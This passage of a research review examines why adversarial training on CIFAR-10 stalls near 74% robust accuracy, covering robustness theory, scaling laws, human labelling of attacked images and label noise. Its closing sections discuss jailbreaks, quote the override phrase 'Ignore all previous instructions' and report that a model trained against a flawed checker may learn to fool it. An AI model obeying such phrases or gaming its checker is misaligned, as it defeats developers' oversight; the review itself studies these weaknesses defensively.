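A classifier can therefore fit attacked training images almost perfectly and have either high or low robust test error. One important difference from Li and Li's theorem is the size of the budget relative to the signal. When the budget τ is 5% of the signal's length, the squared factor in the formula is 0.90. At 95% it is 0.0025, which leaves almost no guarantee. Once the budget equals the signal's length, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. Zhang, Ding and colleagues ran their main experiments with a budget of 5% of the signal's length, on 2 to 22 artificial training examples, and found a sharp boundary between good and bad robust accuracy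 at the location given by the theorem. They report the same pattern for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, after rescaling the images and adding noise.

Overfitting in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is clearly not benign. The effect of the budget there does match the theorems, since robust overfitting is weak or absent at small budgets, and Lee and colleagues gained less from removing hard images as the budget shrank. But a photograph has no single signal patch whose length one could compare with the budget, so the theorems cannot predict the budget at which memorization starts to do harm.

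## The view that networks and computing budgets are too small

A network may memorize the noise in its training images because it is too small to fit them more smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a model needs roughly *n* times *d* parameters to smoothly fit *n* noisy examples of *d* values each. About *n* parameters are enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

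### The universal law of robustness

Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. An attacker must then move an image a distance of at least 1 to lower the output from +1 to 0.

The theorem covers models with *p* parameters and labels between −1 and 1. Part of the variance of the labels, σ², is noise that the input does not determine. If a model's mean squared error on the training examples is lower than this noise level by η, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

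$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about *n* parameters therefore has a Lipschitz constant of order √*d*. The constant can fall to order 1 only when *p* reaches about *nd*. The theorem also assumes that no parameter is enormous and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, and the theorem extends to mixtures of such distributions.

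The proof starts from one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* and from *n* random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function outputs at least one of these two values with probability below about *e*^(−*d*/*L*²). Its chance of fitting all *n* labels is then about *e*^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about *e*^(*p* − *nd*/*L*²), which is tiny unless *p* is at least *nd*/*L*².

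About *nd* parameters are also sufficient. The proof uses a model that stores every training example with its label and places a small smooth bump around each one. Much like the lookup table in Li and Li's argument, this model resists attacks on its training examples but does not generalize to new ones. A network can therefore be as large and smooth as the law requires and still have no robust accuracy on test images.

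### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so *nd* is about 154 million. The 28-10 network has 36 million parameters, the 70-16 network has 267 million and Bartoldson's record network has 366 million. Networks with more than *nd* parameters have been on the leaderboard since 2020. Yet the 70-16 network trained only on the original images was about ten points less robust than the much smaller 28-10 network trained with 20 million synthetic images.

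Robust overfitting also occurs in networks with more than 154 million parameters. In the 2026 comparison of optimizers, a 34-20 network with about 185 million parameters lost five points of robust accuracy late in training with SGD.

The figure of 154 million is rough because it leaves out the theorem's constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the constants for the original theorem and a new version, and both include a factor of 1/512. With that factor, the theorem implies a Lipschitz constant above 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters.

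The dimension *d* is uncertain too, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet. If CIFAR-10's were similar, *nd* would be about 2 million, and every network on the leaderboard's record list has far more parameters than that.

Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison of their theory with real data highly speculative. For MNIST, they estimate that a robust network needs between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained robustly by 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. A shortage of parameters is therefore more plausible for ImageNet than for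 CIFAR-10.

The law helps to explain why adversarial training benefits from larger networks than ordinary training needs, as in the width experiments of Rice and colleagues. It may also explain why robust accuracy declines late in training. Once a network has learned what it can from the images, it can lower its training loss further only by fitting noise, which requires a steeper function in a small network. Stopping training at the noise level avoids this, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping as support. But the theorem compares finished models, not stages of training, so it does not predict when the decline begins. It also uses L2 distance, whereas most benchmarks use L∞.

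### From smooth fits to robust test error

The law relates training error to smoothness, but the benchmarks measure robust error on test images. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked out part of it. For a model with Lipschitz constant *L*, a clean training loss of *R* and an L2 budget of ρ, they proved that

$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

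The test loss of any model is at least σ², because no model can predict noise. A smooth model's loss on attacked training examples is only a little higher than its loss on clean ones. So a smooth model of any size that fits the noise in its training labels has a gap between its training loss on attacked examples and its test loss.

This result cannot explain why the gap is so much wider under attack, because the bound is largest when ρ is zero and there is no attacker. The bound also does not include the number of parameters. More and colleagues point out that this number enters only with extra assumptions about the data, such as isoperimetry. Without such assumptions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order *n*^(1/*d*). For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, which rules out almost nothing.

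### Data that require exponentially large networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, asked directly how large a network must be for low robust test error. They assumed two classes whose points are always at least 2ε apart and an attacker with a budget just below ε, so that a perfectly robust classifier exists. Fitting the training set is comparatively easy. For budgets below ε/2, about *nd* weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify *n* training examples correctly under every allowed attack. For new examples, there are datasets on which every network has a robust error above a fixed constant unless its number of weights is at least of order

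$$\left(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-1)/6}$$

With ε at 8/255 and *d* at 3,072, this is about 10^615.

In the dataset behind this result, all coordinates except the last place each example on a grid whose points are at least 2ε apart. Each grid point belongs to one of the two classes, in an arbitrary pattern. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a flat boundary at 1/2 separates the classes perfectly when there is no attacker. An attacker can move the last coordinate to exactly 1/2, and the network must then store the class of each grid point separately. The number of grid points grows exponentially with *d*, and so does the number of weights needed to store arbitrary labels for most of them. The result also assumes that no region of the data is too rare, which prevents the network from ignoring part of the grid.

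The theorem shows that such data exist, but photographs need not resemble them. Small successive changes to a photograph of a cat do not keep switching its subject between cat and truck. Li and colleagues also proved a version for data on a surface of lower dimension *k*, where the required network size is exponential in *k* instead of *d*. For *k* = 40 and the same budget, their lower bound is about 160,000 weights, up to an unknown constant, and any modern network has more.

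Some researchers have conjectured that robust test accuracy drops because practical networks cannot represent a robust classifier, not because of the training algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with early stopping, since a network that was more robust at epoch 100 than at epoch 200 could represent a better classifier than its final one. Small networks also improve when trained with synthetic images, which shows that they had not reached the limit of what they could represent.

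### A scaling law for adversarial training

Experiments can measure the effect of size without assumptions about the data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, with FID scores from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and a perfect match scores zero. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so they had little chance to overfit to repeated images.

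The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images. With *N* for the number of parameters, *D* for the number of training images, *q* for the FID and the fitted values filled in, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third is a minimum loss that neither change can remove. Poorer images raise this minimum and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less. The researchers fitted the main constants to 40 runs on the best images and the two quality exponents to three other sets. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets they had left out.

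This is the TRADES loss, so they fitted a straight line to get from it to robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Applying these formulas to the record network shows how much each factor contributes. The network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. FID is set to 1.65 in every row of the table except the last.

| | Network term | Image-number term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
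|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Unlimited network, same images | 0 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Unlimited network and number of images | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| The same with perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

By this formula, an unlimited network would add only about four points to the record. Unlimited images of the same quality would add almost six more, and perfect image quality another six. Network size is thus the smallest of the three obstacles on CIFAR-10.

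### Compute-efficient training

A training run takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations, and this rule was never off by more than 1%. The usual rule for language models is 6 × *N* × *D*. Adversarial training multiplies the computation by nine, and most of the remaining difference comes from convolution, which applies each weight at an average of about 145 positions in an image.

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger network leaves room for fewer images. Minimizing the loss under this constraint gives

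$$N^*\propto C^{0.49},\qquad D^*\propto C^{0.51}$$

where *C* is the number of operations. A developer with four times the computation should therefore roughly double both the network and the number of images.

Wang's 70-16 network, an earlier record holder, was too large for its computing budget and was trained on too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained an 82-8 network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as Wang's. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's. Training a network half the optimal size to the same loss takes only about 10% more computation.

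Their largest run used about 1.4 × 10^21 operations and produced the 73.71% record. Its synthetic images came from the three best generators and were mixed with original CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of seven to one. Another network made a single pass through 300 million synthetic images, with no original ones, and reached 71.7%. This network had almost no chance to memorize images by repetition, so memorization can hardly explain why it failed on more than a quarter of attacked test images.

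### The predicted limit near 90%

The 90% limit in the last row of the table comes from putting a loss of 0.48 into the straight line. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. They also put human performance at about 90%, based on their own small study. With the published constants, the formula gives 88.7% at 10^30 operations, so their estimate is for the computation needed to come within about a percentage point of the limit.

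Smaller budgets would still bring large gains if image quality improved. At 10^25 operations, 7,000 times as many as the record run used, the formula predicts about 86% robust accuracy with perfect images and 80% with images from one of the better existing generators.

The formula works well over short distances. It gives 73.7% for the record network, although the close agreement is partly luck. The formula predicts accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack, and the record run also benefited from original images.

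The limit lies far outside the data, since the networks in the fit had at most 316 million parameters and no generator had an FID below 1.65. The straight line from loss to accuracy fits the observed networks closely, but it can't hold at every loss, because it would reach 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34. The limit also depends on the choice of formula. A more complicated formula, which allows for earlier overfitting on poor images, gives a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and a limit of about 87%.

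A third fit, a simple power law through the lowest loss at each level of computation, has no floor. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, which is below the floor of 0.56 that the main formula sets for the same images. The corresponding accuracy predictions are 88% and 80%. The training runs alone therefore do not establish whether the loss levels off, or where. The better reason to expect a limit on accuracy below 100% is that attacks can make an image stop looking like its original label.

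The forecast also applies only to Wide ResNets trained with TRADES and SGD. A different design could have different constants, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has already passed the record. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that further progress needs better algorithms and network designs, so the figure of 10^30 is best read as the compute needed to continue without them.

### Other scaling studies

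A smaller study came to a gloomier result about computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then took the best network at each level of computation and found that robust accuracy grew in proportion to

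$$C^{0.01}$$

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, for example raising it from 60% to about 61.4%. The exponent behind this estimate has one significant figure, so the true gain could be up to 50% smaller or larger. But electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

The next year's record was well above this curve. By the rule above for estimating computation, it took roughly 34 times as much as the largest of these 320 runs. Extending the curve to that amount gives about 62%, up from the study's best result of 60.14%, but the record was 73.71%. The likely reason is that Debenedetti and colleagues added computation mainly through larger networks, more attack steps and longer training on the same images, while Bartoldson and colleagues also added hundreds of millions of new images. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that extra computation helped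 much more when training included synthetic images, and that network size also mattered more in that case.

Their results may also be somewhat low, since they got 59.92% when they repeated a published setup that had reached 63.58%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. They suspect that some leading methods depend on small details of training. They acknowledge that they ran each setup only once and have no confidence intervals.

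*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models that had not been adversarially trained. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The share of successful attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models tended to be trained on more images, and in a joint fit of both factors, the declines were 0.5 points for images and 12.5 points for parameters.

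The attacks tested by Zimmerli and colleagues changed colours, laid patterns over the picture or altered its style, without a perturbation budget or gradients. An ordinary network can withstand many such changes and still have no robust accuracy at 8/255. The results seem to favour larger networks, but the study left gradient-based attacks to future work, so they do not show how size affects robustness to the attacks used on the leaderboard.

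All these studies also hold the attacker's effort fixed while the defender's grows. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that such experiments support only limited conclusions, because many attacks succeed more often with more computation. Defenders can also use more computation when the model is running, not only during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from this, mostly in small vision-language models, but these depend on training that prepares the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs.

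## The view that the benchmark asks for the impossible

No amount of data or computation can bring robust accuracy to 100% if some attacked images no longer look like their labeled class. The benchmark relies on the assumption that any change within the budget leaves the subject of a photograph recognizable, which is sometimes false for CIFAR-10's small images. A person may see a dog in an attacked photograph of a horse, but "dog" still counts as a mistake. Such an image is invalid, meaning that a human no longer sees its original class in it, and it makes little sense to expect a classifier to give the original label.

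### The human study

Besides the scaling law, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a small study of how people label attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

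The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. A single correct label from an unsure rater was not enough, because unsure raters are often right by luck. Even so, the rule is lenient towards images that fall between two classes. If all four raters guessed at random between "dog" and "horse", at least two would pick the original label 69% of the time.

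The invalid images are of two kinds:

- **Deceptive images** show an object of the wrong class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the published examples, a cat has become a bird and a horse has become a dog. These make up 39% of the invalid images.
- **Ambiguous images** show no clear object at all. The raters described some attacks as blurring part of the object into the background.

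### How much of the error this explains

Invalid images account for 7.3 of the record network's 26.3 points of robust error. The other 19 points come from images that the raters could still label correctly. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without the invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46 | 96.46 |
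| Difference | 16.75 | 16.97 |

Invalid images are a good reason not to expect 100% accuracy, but they explain little of the gap between the network and people. Leaving them out raises accuracy by about six points for both.

Even 7.3 points may be too much to blame on the benchmark. AutoAttack succeeds once it finds one change that fools the network. If that change destroys the subject of the photograph, another allowed change might fool the network and leave the subject visible. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend developing an attack restricted to valid images, and such an attack would probably still succeed on some of the 727.

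The human figures are rough. They come from only three raters, all from the team that built the network. The raters mislabelled about one in eight of the unaltered images, so a third or more of the estimated human error has nothing to do with attacks. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. The 90.46% figure therefore doesn't measure human robust accuracy, and its close match with the predicted limit near 90% only weakly supports that limit.

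### Robust networks and human perception

A larger experiment confirms that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them photographs for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes with an L2 norm of 30 hardly affected the answers when computed on an ordinary network, but moved about 90% of answers away from the original category when computed on an adversarially trained one. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

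These photographs have about 150,000 colour values, so an L2 size of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ImageNet benchmark contains many invalid images. But it suggests that attacks produce more invalid images as networks become more robust, in which case these images would make up a growing share of the remaining error on CIFAR-10.

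In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that robust networks have not necessarily learned human categories, even if attacks on them also fool people. Most of the networks' remaining mistakes therefore cannot be assumed to be excusable. The researchers used a generative model to make 1,008 images, each of which a pair of robust ImageNet networks confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

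The four networks used to make the images matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The two networks in a pair always disagree, so these figures have to average about 50% and are useful only for comparing the four networks with one another. None was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they had no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were no closer to people.

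Reznik and colleagues did not keep their images within a perturbation budget of any photograph, so their result can't be used to estimate how many benchmark images are invalid. But it is consistent with the human study on CIFAR-10, where the network failed on 1,902 images that people could still recognize.

### Labels that no longer fit during training

Attacks used in training can make invalid images too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a photograph of a horse that, after the ten-step PGD attack used in training, looks like a dog, a horse or something in between, but is still labeled "horse". In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that such mismatches between image and label act like wrong labels, or label noise, and cause robust overfitting.

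They treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities, such as 90% dog and 10% horse. An attack changes these probabilities, but the trainer keeps the original image's label. They measure this mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. They proved that the share of wrong labels is at least the average mismatch, apart from a small sampling error. If attacks lowered the true probability of every label from 100% to 90%, about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels would count as wrong, even though every image would still look mostly like its label.

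For an attacker who knows the true probabilities, they also proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, *p*:

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-s$$

Here ε is the budget, *q* is the average true probability of the labels on the original images, and *L* limits how fast the true probability changes as the image changes. σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability, and *s* is the sampling error. At small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images. If the original labels were all certain, *q* would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. A version for attacks on a trained network subtracts further error terms.

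As in the view that networks memorize hard images, the damage comes when the network starts to fit the labels that don't match. In support of this, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that error under attack jumped as the share of random labels in the training data grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. That could explain why clean accuracy holds up while robust accuracy falls.

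### Tests of the label-noise account

The most direct test is to remove the repeated attacks from training. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. At an attack budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly. It did not rise this way with the original images, or with images altered by random noise of up to 80/255, which made them about as hard to learn from but did not push them towards another class. Harmful training images can therefore cause overfitting without a new attack at every step, although the effect was prominent only at fairly large budgets.

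The label-noise explanation also predicts what happens in very long runs. In ordinary training on partly wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and fall again. Dong, Liu and Shang found the same pattern when they adversarially trained a fairly large Wide ResNet at a fixed learning rate. Its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error rose and did not fall again, and in a small one it only fell.

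They then replaced each attacked CIFAR-10 image's label with a mixture of 80% the softened prediction of a network they had already trained adversarially and 20% the original label. They chose the mixing ratio and the amount of softening automatically, using held-back images. The new labels removed almost all of the late decline (first two rows of the next table).

Softer targets may also have helped for a reason other than better labels, since they discourage a network from memorizing hard images. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) got a similar benefit from making the labels worse. At every epoch, they gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen share of the training images, starting at 5% and raising the share whenever robust accuracy on held-back images fell. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from the two studies, which used somewhat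 different training settings.

| Study | Training labels | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Original | 47.4 | 41.4 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Mixed with a network's predictions | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Original | 48.1 | 43.3 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | All softened by the same 10% | 48.6 | 43.4 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Random wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 48.7 | 47.9 |

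Adding random labels that change every epoch can stop the decline in robust accuracy, but this doesn't refute Dong, Liu and Shang's account of robust overfitting. The mismatch they describe comes from a label that stays the same throughout training, whereas a wrong label that keeps changing is hard to memorize. But because a method can stop the decline without correcting any labels, the success of relabelling is weaker evidence for their account.

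### Timing and the size of the budget

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that robust overfitting followed immediately whenever they cut the learning rate, and that robust accuracy held steady to the end of the run when they never cut it. Labels fit attacked images badly both before and after the cut, so label noise alone can't explain when the decline begins. Overfitting probably follows the cut because a lower learning rate lets the network fit the bad labels much sooner. Robust accuracy declined without any cut in the long runs of Dong, Liu and Shang, but those runs used no weight penalty and lasted for 1,000 epochs.

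A second objection to the label-noise account is that larger training budgets should distort the labels more and so worsen robust overfitting, but Wang, Li and colleagues found that it was worst at a budget of about 10/255 and became milder beyond that. The account could still hold if, at very large budgets, the network can no longer fit the attacked images and so doesn't memorize their labels. The measurements also conflict, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues found more severe overfitting at 16/255 than at 8/255.

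Wang, Li and colleagues base their own explanation on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that an attacker can easily alter. Suppose an attack adds faint dog patterns to a training image of a cat. After the learning rate cut, the network can memorize this image as a cat, and it begins to treat those dog patterns as signs of a cat. A test image of a dog already contains such patterns, so an attacker can now more easily make the network classify it as a cat.

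This predicts that if the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the learning rate was cut, it will more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that, across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of error grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

Their explanation is close to the label-noise account. In both, the network learns to give the old label to an image that contains evidence of another class, but the accounts differ on whether a person could see that evidence. Faint dog patterns can mislead a network in a picture that everyone would still call a cat, so the experiment with a fixed set of attacked images would give the same result whether or not people could see the patterns. Visible label changes are probably too rare to cause most of the decline, because only about 7% of test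 images became invalid even under AutoAttack against the most robust network. Measuring their share of the decline directly would require people to label attacked training images, which none of these studies did on any scale.

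## The view that repairing found attacks leaves others open

The explanations so far attribute poor robust accuracy to the images, the network or the benchmark. A broader objection is that each round of adversarial training removes the failures that a search has just found, but nothing guarantees that the number of remaining failures will fall towards zero.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes an arms race over language models in which an attacker finds a new method, developers train the model to resist it, and similar methods still work. A new attack takes few resources, while a defence takes substantial effort and protects poorly against other types of attack. The phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with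 programs written in C and C++, where decades of research on memory errors had little success. Proving the code correct did work, as did using a language that rules out such errors. Certified training attempts the first of these remedies for classifiers.

No search can list every attack, even on one small photograph. With a budget of 8/255, each colour channel of each pixel can take up to 17 values, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, or about 10^3780. A run of 200 epochs trains on 200 of them. This alone doesn't show that repairs fail, because an ordinary classifier also trains on a tiny share of all possible photographs and still recognizes most new ones. Their success depends on how far each repair carries over to attacks that the search did not find, which experiments can measure.

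### Three kinds of coverage

Adversarial training uses PGD in place of the worst allowed change, the training images in place of all images, and a perturbation budget in place of everything a real attacker might do. Each substitution can leave attacks open, so there are three kinds of coverage to check:

- resistance to other attacks within the budget on the same training images
- resistance to attacks within the budget on new images
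- resistance to kinds of change that the budget does not allow

PGD training does fairly well against other attacks within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about one percentage point lower than under 40-step PGD. A network with 74% robust accuracy therefore misclassifies, under AutoAttack, about one in 75 of the images that withstand PGD. The comparison uses test images, so it is indirect evidence about training images, but there is little reason to expect a much larger difference there.

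This kind of coverage depends on training with a strong attack, because training with a one-step attack can lead to catastrophic overfitting. Changes to the training method can also weaken this coverage, as happened when Lin and colleagues removed high-confidence images.

The robust generalization gap arises because repairs made on training images don't fully cover new images. The repairs carry over to some extent, since adversarially trained networks have higher robust accuracy on new images than ordinary networks, whose robust accuracy is about zero. Once robust overfitting begins, however, further repairs add more failures on new images than they remove, so the number of undiscovered failures can rise.

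Adversarial training against one kind of change can leave a classifier with no robustness to others. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ budget. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, with a median of six tries. The network had never trained on such changes, so these results are evidence about the choice of budget more than about repairing found attacks.

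Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. The network with the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, so the attacker needs about 16 tries on average. The best ordinary network misclassifies about 0.5%, which raises the average to about 200.

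### Why image attacks are a favourable case for patching

Goodfellow and colleagues chose norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. This account comes from a paper by Gilmer, Goodfellow and others, who add that the best solutions seem not to have carried over. The toy problem is still a useful test of repairing found attacks, because it gives the trainer several advantages that are rare elsewhere.

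The budget defines which changes are allowed. The trainer also knows the right answer for each attacked image, which is the original label, except for the small share of images that become invalid. Each training update includes a new search for attacks, so the attacks never go out of date. Researchers can use public benchmarks to compare the resulting networks under the same attacks.

Searching for attacks also takes little effort, as Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many published defences, emphasized in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Anyone who can train a network can also attack it, because both tasks rely on gradients, whereas compiled software has no gradient that leads to its bugs. Carlini said that checking a new defence for image classifiers takes about two days.

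Researchers still made serious mistakes despite these advantages. Carlini gave the example of a defence from a leading security conference. The attack in the defence's own evaluation appeared to raise the network's accuracy from 92% to 100% on a sample of images. When Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell to 5%.

More than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared by the time of the talk. The record CIFAR-10 network trained on about 500 million attacked images and still failed on more than a quarter of attacked test images, most of which people could recognize. The best-case argument against patching is that if so many repairs leave so many failures under such good conditions, a developer with a vaguer goal and a weaker search should not expect to remove them all.

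### What this suggests about language models

Bartoldson and colleagues are concerned that if no strong defence exists for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10, it may be impractical or impossible to make foundation models (large, general-purpose models, including language models) robust. Part of their concern is the amount of computation required. By their estimates, training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10^22 operations. Training the record CIFAR-10 network, which sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, took about a thirtieth of that. Matching human performance on the same task would take about 25 million times as much computation as training the language model.

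In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models lack most of the advantages of the image task. Their main example is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

Harmful content has no formal definition, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence can also get a perfect score by running the same judge on its own outputs and blocking any it labels harmful.

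The set of possible attacks on a language model has no clear boundary either. An image attack has to stay close to the original photograph, because if it turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier is right to label it a dog. A jailbreak can be any text, since harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input. Some attackers can also retrain the model or delete parts of it.

The lack of an efficient way to search for attacks matters most for patching. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. In 2025, people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Developers therefore trained models mainly on known attacks, without the new search that PGD runs at every update. When they changed a commercial model without announcing it, outside researchers could not tell whether a repair also stopped other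 attacks or only blocked the published one.

Rando and colleagues see little hope for solving the broader problems without progress on narrow, formal ones, and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. Results can differ greatly between attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that larger size gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of computation, but hardly any against one that needs little. The study did not test repairs, but it shows why testing with only one attack can mislead.

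The AI safety research organization FAR.AI drew a similar conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They compared this with ordinary software, which also has undiscovered flaws but has become much harder to break into over time. They estimated a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. By "solved" they meant only that attackers can't in practice use the flaws to cause a catastrophe, though they may still cause bounded losses.

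These researchers worry that other AI models, as well as human attackers, could exploit a model's flaws. Many plans for making advanced AI safe use one model to train or check another. If the checking model has flaws, training may teach the other model to exploit them, because outputs that fool the checker earn a high score.

### Why other systems may be easier to repair

The image task is unusually demanding in some ways, so it may be a poor guide to other systems. A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign every image to one of ten classes, however unclear the image is, and gets no credit for refusing. Many real systems can refuse a suspicious input, try again or refer it to a person.

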